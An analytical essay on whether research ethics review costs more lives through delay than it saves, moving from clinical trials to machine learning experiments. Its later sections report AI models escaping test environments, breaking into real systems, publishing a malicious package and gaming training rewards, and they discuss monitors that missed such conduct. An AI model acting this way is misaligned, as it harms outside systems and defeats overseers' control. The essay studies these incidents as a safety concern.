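The most widely cited estimate comes from Simon Whitney, a physician with a law degree, and the legal scholar Carl Schneider. In 2011 they looked at ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in about 17,200 people with suspected heart attacks. British doctors could get consent by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain enrolled about 6,000 patients and the United States about 400.

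Hunter reproduces the calculation:

$$19{,}633 \times 0.056 \times 8 \times 0.75 \approx 6{,}600$$

Whitney and Schneider estimated that the trial of a heart attack treatment finished eight months late and that the delay led to the loss of 6,538 lives. They multiplied the eight months by the monthly number of American heart attack patients who could have had the treatment, the 5.6 deaths it prevented per 100 patients, and the 75-percentage-point rise in its eventual use. They presumably used unrounded inputs.

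Each month of delay adds about 825 deaths, so the total depends heavily on how late the trial was:

| Assumption | Delay in months | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate by Rory Collins, a leader of the trial, and colleagues | 6 | 4,950 |
| The US enrolls as many patients a month as Britain | 8 | 6,600 |
| The US enrolls as many patients per head of population as Britain | 20 | 16,500 |

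City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* gives the range of estimates as 3,600 to 10,000, which leaves out the 20-month case.

All three delay estimates use Britain as the standard, but Britain enrolled unusually many patients, 177 a month. The United States enrolled 12, and the other 14 countries averaged 23 each. If the United States had matched that average, the trial would have finished about three weeks sooner, which by the same formula would have saved around 600 lives. That average is too low a standard, because the United States had far more heart attack patients than most of those countries. But the trial's leaders were British, and British hospitals might well have enrolled the most patients even under identical consent rules. Whitney and Schneider accept that they can't prove how much of the delay came from the American rules.

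The number also doesn't measure how long ethics boards take. The delay came from slow enrollment, which Whitney and Schneider blame on the consent rules, and none of the eight months was spent waiting for a board's decision. In a later editorial, Whitney describes the delays in heart attack research as "consent-related". Hunter notes that other critics have used the argument to make much more sweeping claims. He applies the formula to review time by replacing the eight months with 77 days, the average time applications spent in review in New South Wales, and gets 2,087 lives. Hunter presents this as the Australian case, but the formula still counts American patients. The figure also holds only if the whole wait delays the end of the trial.

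Hunter argues that regulation shouldn't be blamed for the harm caused by seeking consent, because researchers ought to get consent whether or not a rule requires it. That is a good reason to exclude some of the 6,600 deaths, but not all of them, because the duty to get consent doesn't require a 1,750-word form. Regulation should be blamed only for the delay beyond what a reasonable consent process would have caused, and nobody has measured that.

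Nor was ISIS-2 a typical trial. Heart attacks are common, the treatment worked very well, and most doctors adopted it. A trial of a drug that turns out to be useless costs no lives by finishing late, as Hunter points out. (A trial that shows a common treatment to be harmful can save lives, though, so a disappointing result isn't always worthless.)

Since boards can't know in advance which trials will succeed, the useful figure is the average number of deaths a delay causes per trial. If one trial in 100 were as valuable as ISIS-2 and the rest saved nobody, a 77-day delay would cause about 20 deaths per trial. If it were one in 1,000, the average would be about two. Nobody seems to know the true rate, which is a serious problem for extrapolating from this one trial to the tens of thousands of deaths that Whitney, according to Astral Codex Ten's review of his book, attributes to the stricter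 system since the 1990s.

### What researchers do while they wait

Hunter's main reply is that calculations like these should track the researcher rather than the project, because researchers work on other studies while they wait. The wait does almost no harm if researchers can apply for the next study while they finish the current one, because the next study then starts on time. If they can't, they do the same amount of research but get every result later. Christie's estimate already accounts for this second case, because it assumes that Australian scientists make all the same discoveries two months late.

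The argument is weaker for nurses and coordinators whom a grant pays to work on a single trial. If they can do nothing useful during a 77-day wait, a three-year grant loses 7% of their time. Hunter thinks they can usually find constructive work on the project, which is plausible for staff who can write training materials but less so for a nurse whose job is to enroll patients.

Seasonal diseases are another exception, since a flu trial approved two weeks after the season ends has to wait for the next one. Delays can be worse in an epidemic, because there may be no later outbreak in which to enroll patients.

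The argument fails most clearly for a single critical trial. The ISIS-2 investigators' other work during the delay would have had to prevent thousands of deaths to make up for the late result. Few projects could do that, so total research output is the wrong measure for the rare trials that account for most of the lives at stake.

Hunter concedes that his argument may not hold if regulation considerably changes the types of research people do, and the evidence on abandoned studies suggests that it changes them at least somewhat. Hunter also expects paperwork to take only a little of researchers' time, much of it spent on work that is useful anyway. But most of the 15 centers in Christie's survey said that the effort of ethics submissions limited their participation in other trials. They may have exaggerated, since 12 hours doesn't sound like much for a hospital department. If they were right,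 the ethics submissions for one cancer trial helped keep those hospitals from joining others.

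## Whether the delays are repaid in prevented harm

If an ethics board stops a dangerous trial, nobody can prove that the trial would have hurt the people who joined it. Critics of review can therefore cite dated delays, while its defenders have few prevented harms to show. Studies that researchers never proposed also leave no record.

### Why prevented harm is hard to count

Refusals would be the easiest benefit of review to count, but they are rare. Dutch committees rejected none of the 443 studies they decided on in mid-2019. Simon Whitney, who served on Stanford's review board, has written that he knows of no American board that tracks how many abusive proposals it turns down.

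Much of the protection must therefore come from the changes that boards request. In the 43-site veterans' study, only 12% of sites asked for changes to the study's procedures or substance, and the researchers didn't measure whether those changes helped participants.

Review may also prevent harm by making researchers plan more carefully before they apply. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Undark that it's hard to imagine researchers writing the same protocols and consent forms if no committee were going to read them. If London is right, even a board that approves every application unchanged could be preventing harm.

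A controlled experiment could in principle measure whether review prevents enough harm to justify its delays, but *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found none among its 198 papers. Sixteen of the papers discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either in a measurable way. If review halved the risk of death from two in 10,000 participants to one in 10,000, an experiment would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

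### What the regulators measure

Neither the FDA nor OHRP, which oversee American ethics boards, has assessed how well the boards protect people, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Their inspections check whether boards follow the rules. From 2010 to 2021 the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and OHRP averaged seven, covering less than 1% of the boards it oversees. The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections. Its warning letters mostly cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, and fixing these wouldn't show that a board's decisions were sound.

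GAO also interviewed 11 boards. Nine collected performance data, mostly on workload, speed, satisfaction and compliance. Only three tracked unexpected problems, violations or complaints from participants, and one surveyed participants about their experience. Coleman and Bouësseau had already objected in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* (2008) that audits and accreditation assess a committee's structure and procedures, and so can't show whether participants are safer.

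The health department's inspector general called for work on performance measures in 1998, and a presidential bioethics commission made a similar recommendation in 2011. GAO found that neither had led to a working method. The board's effect is hard to isolate, partly because sponsors, hospitals and investigators also protect participants.

GAO lists some substitutes for a direct measure, such as having outside experts observe board meetings or having researchers send boards mock protocols to see whether they spot the ethical problems. GAO ran a similar test in 2009, sending three for-profit boards a protocol for a fictitious medical device that matched the FDA's examples of risky ones. Two boards rejected it on safety grounds, and the third, which has since closed, approved it, Undark reports. Three boards are too few to give a failure rate, but the test did at least measure whether boards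 notice danger.

HHS agreed to examine such approaches. It consulted an advisory committee in 2023 and held a public meeting on four approaches in October 2024, but it has not adopted any new ones. GAO still closed the recommendation as implemented because HHS had convened the experts.

### Deaths among research participants

No national death rate for research participants seems to exist. In *Eight Years after Jesse's Death, Are Human Research Subjects Any Safer?* (2008), Paul Gelsinger, whose son Jesse died in a gene therapy trial, and the bioethicist Adil Shamoo cite a study that found only eight deaths and 386 adverse events reported to OHRP. They argue that such events are underreported. The counts can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many people took part.

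When officials revised the Common Rule, they considered a central database of adverse events, which might have allowed comparisons between boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters objected that data from such varied studies wouldn't support general conclusions. The veterans' hospitals publish a rate of serious unexpected harms, but it counts studies rather than people and has no comparison group of studies done without review.

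### Whitney's case against the stricter rules

In *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), Whitney accepts that research needs oversight and describes abuses such as the Willowbrook study, in which researchers gave hepatitis to severely disabled children. Whitney mainly criticizes the stricter enforcement that began in 1998 and wants to return to something like the earlier system. According to Strahan's review of the book (2023), Whitney calls the present system's benefits "the most hypothetical" and its costs "the most exorbitant" of the burdens on scientists.

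Whitney could find only five unexpected deaths caused by research over 25 years, or two per decade, and no good evidence that such deaths were more common before 1998. Those are deaths that review failed to prevent, and the number it did prevent depends on how many there would have been under the old rules. If the true rate had fallen from four deaths per decade to two, the change would be too small to distinguish from chance.

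But that uncertainty doesn't justify the stricter rules. Even a fall from 20 deaths per decade to two would mean fewer than two lives saved a year. The rules could have saved many more only if research used to cause many deaths that never became public, which is possible given how poor the reporting is.

The order of events also fits Whitney's view. *Astralcodexten IRB history error* points out that regulators suspended research at Duke in May 1999, four months before Jesse Gelsinger died and two years before the death of Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. The crackdown therefore began before Roche's death, although people sometimes describe it as a response to that death. Stricter enforcement didn't prevent either death, but its effects may have taken years to spread.

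Running the boards costs about $100 million a year, compliance and delay cost $1.5 billion a year, and late results cause deaths. The best-known estimate of those deaths is roughly 6,600 for the ISIS-2 heart attack trial. In 2002, OHRP stopped a study of how much fluid to give patients on ventilators, and the halt lasted about a year. Critics attribute thousands of deaths to it, but the completed trial found no significant difference in deaths between its two treatments. The halt probably kept patients on ventilators for extra days, since those who got less fluid came off them sooner.

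### What a break-even calculation needs

The stricter rules break even on lives if they prevent as many deaths as they cause through delay. The deaths they cause can be written as

$$\text{deaths per year} = T \times p \times d \times 27$$

Here $T$ is the number of trials a year, $p$ is the share that are as valuable as ISIS-2, and $d$ is the number of days the rules delay each result. The 27 is the number of deaths per day of delay that the ISIS-2 estimate implies.

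Suppose the stricter rules delay 1,000 trials a year by ten days each. They then cause 270,000 × $p$ deaths a year, where $p$ is the share of trials as valuable as ISIS-2. If the rules prevent two deaths a year, they break even when $p$ is one in 135,000, or one such trial every 135 years. Such trials have surely been more frequent than that. If the rules prevent 200 deaths a year, they break even when $p$ is one in 1,350.

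Whitney is therefore probably right that the stricter rules cause more deaths than they prevent, as long as $d$ is not close to zero. It could be close to zero, because a trial may be waiting for something other than its ethics board. Nobody seems to have measured $d$ for the few large trials that matter most.

Estimates of total deaths from these delays deserve much less confidence. One reviewer of Whitney's book guessed that delays from ethics review kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year. By the same arithmetic, review would have to delay between five and 48 trials as valuable as ISIS-2 by 77 days each, every year, to cause that many deaths. Trials that valuable seem to be much rarer, although the harm from delaying many smaller gains could add up.

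If preventing a death is worth $10 million, spending $1.6 billion a year would have to prevent 160 deaths a year to break even. But that sum pays for the whole system, including the parts Whitney would keep, so it can't be compared with the benefits of the post-1998 rules alone.

Counting deaths also misses much of the purpose of review. According to Undark, more than 100 men died as a result of the Tuskegee study, but the study would have been an outrage even if all the untreated men had survived, because the researchers deceived them.

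The same problem arises with SUPPORT, a trial at 22 US sites from 2004 to 2009 that compared higher and lower oxygen levels for premature babies, both within the accepted range. Babies who got less oxygen were less likely to develop an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. GAO reports that in 2013 OHRP found that the lead site's consent forms had left out the possible risks of each level. Strahan argues that the criticism was unfair because babies in both groups survived better than babies outside the study. That comparison may be misleading, since healthier babies may have been more likely to join. Even if it is sound, it doesn't show whether doctors should have told the parents more.

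### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and relatively healthy, but he had a genetic disorder that limits the liver's ability to remove ammonia from the blood. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the affected gene. The trial was an early test of safety and was not expected to benefit him. He died four days later from a severe immune reaction to the virus.

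The RAC, the FDA and an ethics board had all reviewed the trial. The RAC wanted the team to inject the virus into a peripheral vein instead of delivering it directly to the liver. The FDA worried that the virus might then reach reproductive cells, and made the team return to liver delivery. It's unclear whether injecting it into a peripheral vein would have saved him.

Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* reports that FDA investigators found Gelsinger's liver function too poor and his ammonia level too high when he started the trial. They also found that the researchers hadn't told participants that animals had died after higher doses, and that earlier participants had suffered serious side effects. The lead investigator, James Wilson, owned stock in the company developing the therapy. Wilson denied that money had affected the study and said nobody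 could have predicted the reaction, according to the Science History Institute. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient's Death* reports that the university and the FDA presented different findings to the RAC that December.

If the FDA was right, much of what went wrong happened after approval. A longer review wouldn't have stopped the team from enrolling a patient whose ammonia was too high. Prompt action on the earlier side effects might have halted the trial before that patient joined. NIH proposed requiring researchers to disclose deaths and serious adverse events in gene therapy trials within 15 days, which would add paperwork without delaying the start of a study.

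Better prior review might have helped in Roche's case. The Hopkins researchers gave her hexamethonium, which the FDA had not approved for use in people, and OHRP criticized the ethics board for failing to ask them for more information about it. Asking need not have made the review much longer.

Gelsinger's death also delayed research. The FDA suspended human studies at the university's gene therapy institute in January 2000, and the university eventually closed the program. Live Science attributes a decade-long stall in the field to his death, which probably overstates its effect, since leukemia cases in a French gene therapy trial were another serious setback. But if the death delayed every project in the field by even one year, each lost more time than six 57-day biosafety reviews would have taken. Review that prevents a scandal can therefore save research time as well as lives.

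### Recombinant DNA and the disasters that didn't happen

In 50 years nobody has documented a public health disaster caused by recombinant DNA research. The rules may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger, and the record alone doesn't show which.

The years after 1978 are more informative, because NIH relaxed containment while the research grew to thousands of laboratories. If strict containment had been controlling a common hazard, accidents should have followed. Their absence is good evidence that ordinary cloning in laboratory bacteria was safe and that the 1976 rules added little protection there. It is much weaker evidence about experiments that still need special approval, such as cloning the genes for lethal toxins.

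A clean record also can't rule out a rare catastrophe. After three million experiments without a disaster, one can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about one in a million per experiment. That is reassuring if the worst outcome is a sick technician, but if it is a pandemic that kills ten million people, the average could still be up to ten deaths per experiment.

Some of the clearest cases of laboratory accidents involve natural pathogens. In 2004, workers infected at a virology institute in Beijing passed SARS on to others, and one person died. The NIH Guidelines wouldn't have required review of work with an unmodified SARS virus. It's hard to say how common such accidents are. GAO has long recommended that a single federal body evaluate the combined risk of high-containment laboratories, but the government had not acted on this by December 2025.

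For research on the most dangerous pathogens, review needs to reduce the risk of a pandemic only slightly to justify the delays. If delays caused 100 deaths a year and a laboratory pandemic would kill ten million people, review would save lives overall if it lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by more than one in 100,000. The delays may cause fewer deaths than that, since the 2017 framework led to only four department-level reviews in more than seven years. GAO also found no broad agreement on how far the research had directly led to vaccines or treatments.

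A large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any rule, so it matters whether biosafety review lowers the risk, and nobody has shown by how much. Vague definitions also subject harmless experiments to review, which delays them without making a pandemic any less likely.

### Whether restraint won public trust

LeRoy Walters gives some support to Berg and Singer's claim that openness in 1974 helped scientists avoid restrictive laws. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he argues that this openness raised public confidence because scientists had warned of a hazard before anyone was hurt. He contrasts this with the false reassurances people got about the blood supply in the early years of AIDS and about beef during the mad cow crisis.

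Congress left NIH in charge, and late in 1978 NIH added members to the RAC who represented a wider range of public opinion. By then the committee had been meeting in public for years. But the scientists' own warning had helped create the alarm that Congress was responding to, as Watson complained. Walters gives reasons to think that openness helped the scientists survive the scrutiny, which is a weaker claim than saying it prevented the scrutiny.

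Later cases are less encouraging. Gene therapy lost public trust after one death, even though it had its own public review committee. In January 2012, Ron Fouchier, Yoshihiro Kawaoka and other flu researchers began a year-long voluntary pause on their experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible. The US government stopped funding such work anyway in 2014, and in 2026 it permanently banned federal money for the most dangerous experiments.

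Recombinant DNA scientists soon had reassuring findings from the Falmouth conference about their standard strain of *E. coli*, but flu researchers have had none about viruses adapted to spread between mammals.

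## Whether the estimates carry over to machine learning experiments

A 60-day ethics review makes a three-year clinical trial about 5% longer. Many machine learning experiments take only hours or days, and researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment. The same wait could therefore take up a much larger share of their time. But software can check some of these experiments in minutes, and they don't require enrolling patients before they start.

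### One hundred training runs

In a training run, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model does better on a set of examples or tasks. Suppose a team does 100 runs one after another and each takes two days, for a total of 200 days. If it can do nothing else useful while it waits for a review, the formula for added time gives these results:

| Runs reviewed | Wait for each review | Time added | Slowdown |
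|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 2 days | 200 days | 100% |
| 2 | 60 days | 120 days | 60% |
| 2 | 2 days | 4 days | 2% |

A two-day wait for approval is shorter than the median for any type of ethics review at Boston University, UNC, UT Southwestern or Mount Sinai, but it doubles the length of the project if every run needs approval. A 60-day wait, about as long as UNC's full board takes, lengthens the project less because only two runs need it.

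The last row assumes that identifying the two risky runs takes no time. If a program screens every run in ten minutes, screening adds 17 hours, or 0.3%. If staff have to confirm that each of the other 98 runs is exempt, as many universities require for surveys, and spend a day on each, the team loses another 98 days. The team would lose no time if it only had to notify the reviewer when a run began, as in the notice-only category of the NIH Guidelines.

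### Faster experiments and AI agents

Two days is much too long for some of the work that AI agents now do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes agents that generate ideas, write and run code, analyze the results and draft reports. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, collected developers' reported speeds for such systems. The AI Scientist, which does computer science research, worked through about 50 ideas in 12 hours. BioResearcher took about 8 hours to get from a literature search to finished computational experiments, which normally takes people 7 to 14 weeks.

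The last row of the table below comes from a September 2026 report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It covers seven runs of hacking tests.

| Work | Time it takes | Time added by a two-day review of each |
|---|---|---|
| One idea, AI Scientist | About 15 minutes | 200 times the work |
| One study, BioResearcher | About 8 hours | 6 times the work |
| One hacking test, Claude models | 10 to 34 hours | 1.4 to 4.8 times the work |

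The seven tests aren't typical experiments, because they all went wrong and a longer run has more time to go wrong. Large training runs can also last much longer than two days. A two-day review before a 60-day run would add only about 3% to the time it takes.

Reviewing each 15-minute experiment separately would make no sense. Even if a reviewer approved all 50 ideas as a batch, 12 hours of work would take 60 days. A single 60-day review of a research program that then ran for a year would add 16% to its length, but the reviewer would have to approve experiments that nobody had thought of yet. Because the approval couldn't list the experiments, it would have to limit the agent's access to things like the internet or members of the public.

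The number of runs also makes it impractical for people to read them all. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. Reading them at an hour each would take one person about 70 working years.

### Where biomedical figures mislead

Biomedical estimates understate how much review delays fast, sequential work. At UNC, researchers wait a median of 12 days to hear that a study is exempt. That is 12–24% of a project that takes 7 to 14 weeks, but 36 times as long as the 8 hours BioResearcher takes. Hebenstreit and colleagues suggest that future AI could speed up the mental part of biomedical research by up to 100 times and the physical part by up to 25 times, though most of the eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that experiments would speed up that much. If research accelerates and review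 doesn't, review will take up a growing share of each project.

A machine learning team with its code and computers ready does not have to wait for hospital contracts, so every day of review may delay the result.

Because machine learning experiments lack these other obstacles, some biomedical figures are also far too high for them. The 784 days that a stroke trial typically needed to open a site are a poor guide to a training run, which has no sites to open.

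Running experiments in parallel shortens a project but doesn't necessarily reduce the proportion of time added by review. If the team in the worked example did its 100 runs in ten batches of ten, the project would take 20 days instead of 200 without review, but a two-day review before each batch would double that to 40. The team could save time by submitting the next batch for review while the current one was running, but only if the next batch didn't depend on the current results or the reviewer would approve several possible versions in advance.

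### Hazards that can be undone

Most training runs don't affect anybody while they are running. The dangerous experiments are those in which a model can act on outside computers, the subjects don't know they are in a study, or other people could misuse the result.

Some mistakes in training a model are also easy to reverse, because developers can return to an earlier saved copy, which doctors can't do with a patient. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun gaming its rewards, for example by adding notes to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy.

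If the worst outcome is losing three days, a two-day review of every run is worthwhile only if it prevents that outcome in at least two runs out of three. Monitoring the runs and reverting when something goes wrong would take less time. This reasoning doesn't apply to harm outside the laboratory. In one of the hacking tests, a Claude model published a malicious software package that 15 real computer systems installed in about an hour, and deleting the model would not have undone that.

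### Ethics boards and computer security

Existing ethics boards review little machine learning research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, point out that under US rules, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. A board therefore has no reason to ask whether a new algorithm could help a government spy on people. Many boards don't review a study at all if it is about an algorithm rather than people.

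Computer security researchers have more experience of this gap. For *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the field's four top conferences in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, all but 17 mentioned a board's approval. Nine mentioned that the researchers had wanted a review but had no board to ask. Only 52 of the other 1,038 papers mentioned approval, but many of the 1,038 were purely theoretical and probably didn't need it.

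The best-known failure concerned the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Researchers testing whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software experimented on the kernel without its developers' consent. They consulted their ethics board only after peer reviewers told them to, and the board decided that the project wasn't human-subjects research. A conference accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it after the experiment became controversial. The board neither delayed the study nor protected anyone. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also cite earlier work that found boards often lack the expertise to judge security research, so sending them more of it might lengthen waits without improving decisions.

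Conferences have partly filled the gap by reviewing ethics themselves. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others with conditions. ICLR, another, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. Because this review happens after the experiments are finished, it doesn't delay them, and it can prevent harm only by discouraging later studies.

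### Stanford's review of AI grants

Stanford University has tried reviewing AI research before it starts. Its Ethics and Society Review, set up in 2020, covers proposals for grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Researchers submit a statement of a page or more with their proposal, describing the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how the design will reduce them.

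HAI first judges the proposals on their merits and sends on for review only those it wants to fund. At least two faculty members from different fields read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases and either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond. HAI makes the final decision and doesn't release the money until the process is over.

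In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on 10 of the 35 smaller ones (29%), and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the smaller grants, the reviewers raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

In a survey by Bernstein and colleagues, 58% of the researchers who replied felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Only about two-thirds of the project leaders replied, and if the review had influenced none of the others, the share would be about 38%. In interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change, though one of them had switched to a new main research question. Another researcher couldn't act on the panel's advice about data collection because the data had already been collected. The results are probably biased in the review's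 favor, because the people who designed it also ran the study and a few interviewees had applied for the grant because of the review.

The review took little time mainly because it covered each project once, not each experiment. HAI had to add time to its grant schedule, but if this delayed a one-year project by a month, and the team could use half of that month, the slowdown would be about 4%. One team described spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology. No interviewee wanted a shorter statement, although one researcher who went through several rounds called the last one "a little bit like busy work".

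By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The most common risks were bias, in 80% of projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61%. In one case, researchers planning a tool to predict which new chemicals would be toxic realized while writing their statement that others could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicize the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel pushed for stronger measures. The researchers consulted officials and companies, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back to the panel for help. The case shows that reviewers can improve a plan, but not whether the measures worked.

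### The Zurich persuasion study

A study linked to the University of Zurich is an example of what can happen when a committee, unlike the Stanford panel, doesn't control money that researchers want. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI changed minds three to six times as often as humans did, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

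The faculty's ethics committee had considered the plan in April 2024. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers tell participants as much as possible and follow all of Reddit's rules. The forum banned AI comments, so following the rules would have required the moderators' permission, but the researchers ran the study without it. The university later told the news site 404 Media that the committee's recommendations weren't legally binding.

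The researchers also changed the experiment after the review. The committee had approved arguments based on people's values, but the researchers then personalized the comments using guesses about each user's age, race, gender, politics and location. They never sought approval for the change, according to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine, Pursuit. The AI accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counselor, among others. Every comment was checked for harm before it was posted, but by the researchers themselves, who wanted the study to go ahead.

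A longer review probably wouldn't have helped, since the committee had already identified the main problem. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that she would have required the moderators' permission and a chance for participants to withdraw their data afterwards, but that she might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. Catching that would have required a rule, like the one US boards have, that researchers send changes to the study back to the committee, and someone to enforce it.

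Responsibility was also unclear. The university pointed out that the lead researcher had left in September, before the experiment started. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that, after the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The researchers decided not to publish after the outcry. The committee now plans stricter reviews and will consult online communities before experiments on them.

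### What a check before the run could have caught

Anthropic's hacking tests are a better guide to experiments in which the AI itself can cause harm. In these tests, a model has to break into a machine in a made-up network and find a hidden piece of text. A configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the tests, thought it had no connection and told the models so.

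Four Claude models broke into real systems in 2026. One attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another published a malicious package that affected 15 systems, then used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The fourth case happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed some of the records.

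A committee reading the written plan would probably have approved these tests, because the plan would have included the same false statement about internet access. Catching the error required testing the connection. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Testing the connection takes very little time and is needed only once per environment. If an environment is used for 1,000 runs, an hour of checking adds less than four seconds to each.

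Two other incidents in the summer of 2026 show the limits of that check:

| Incident | How the models got out | Would a connection test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four cases | Someone had left the internet connection open by mistake | Yes |
| OpenAI's models enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | They exploited an unknown flaw in a sealed environment | No |
| A Claude model acts without permission in a test by the UK AI Security Institute | The testers had deliberately given it internet access | No |

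Anthropic now asks its partners to do more before a test begins. It asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, which might have revealed the flaw that OpenAI's models found. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another one. Finally, it asks them to state in the instructions which systems are off limits, which might have helped in the British case.

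Predicting how a model will behave is harder. Anthropic's audits before release hadn't revealed misbehavior this severe, partly because the company had never tried a test that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since built one, in which the model that published the package took severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts and two newer models did so in about 30%. A reviewer could require such a test now, but nobody knew to ask for it in the spring.

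Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring during the run. It reports that its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behavior. Another monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the malicious package because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

Skipping the connection test may have delayed the work more than running it would have. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23 and had restarted them by August 31, a halt of up to 39 days. It might have stopped for part of that time anyway, since OpenAI's disclosure two days before the halt had prompted the search for incidents.

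After the fourth case was discovered, the company searched about 481 million records. A first program looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million records, or 1.9%, to a Claude model for closer reading. The search found no other incident as serious. Reading those 9.2 million records at one minute each would take a person about 77 working years, so at this scale even 2% of the records can be too many for human reviewers.

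### Approving training environments inside a company

Anthropic also has something close to pre-approval for part of its training. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Each task and its scoring rule make up an environment, and a badly designed environment can reward cheating. By spring 2026 the company was creating environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated review flagged.

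In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to be recertified before its next use. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The freeze probably delayed research by much less than a month, because the people who had built the environments spent that time testing and fixing them.

University ethics boards have reason to fear approving too much, but Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left some flawed environments in training. One possible reason for the difference is that a company's delays slow its own work, while a university board mostly delays other people. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a warning.

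The company also tested what such reviews prevent. It trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated, then put it through simulated hacking scenarios. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other simulated systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Ethics boards have no comparable evidence, partly because it would be unethical to run dangerous trials just to count the people they hurt. But training on a set of known bad environments is an extreme case. The experiment shows that flawed environments can do damage, but it doesn't show how much damage the review prevents in normal use.

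### Who could require review

The threat of losing federal money has little force against a company that pays for its own research. The July 2026 pathogen policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may affect their eligibility for federal money later. The U.S. Government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all such research would take new legislation. The policy's ban also largely omits purely computational work.

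Companies control other things researchers need. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could attach ethics review to decisions about hiring staff or interns, as Stanford attached it to grants. A company could also require review before granting access to computing power. Anthropic already makes outside testers accept its new safety practices before they can use unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

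But a company can waive its own rules. Anthropic has hired METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the 2026 incidents, with access to company records and staff for at least eight weeks. METR's investigation began after the harm was done, and the agreement gives it no say over which experiments Anthropic runs next.
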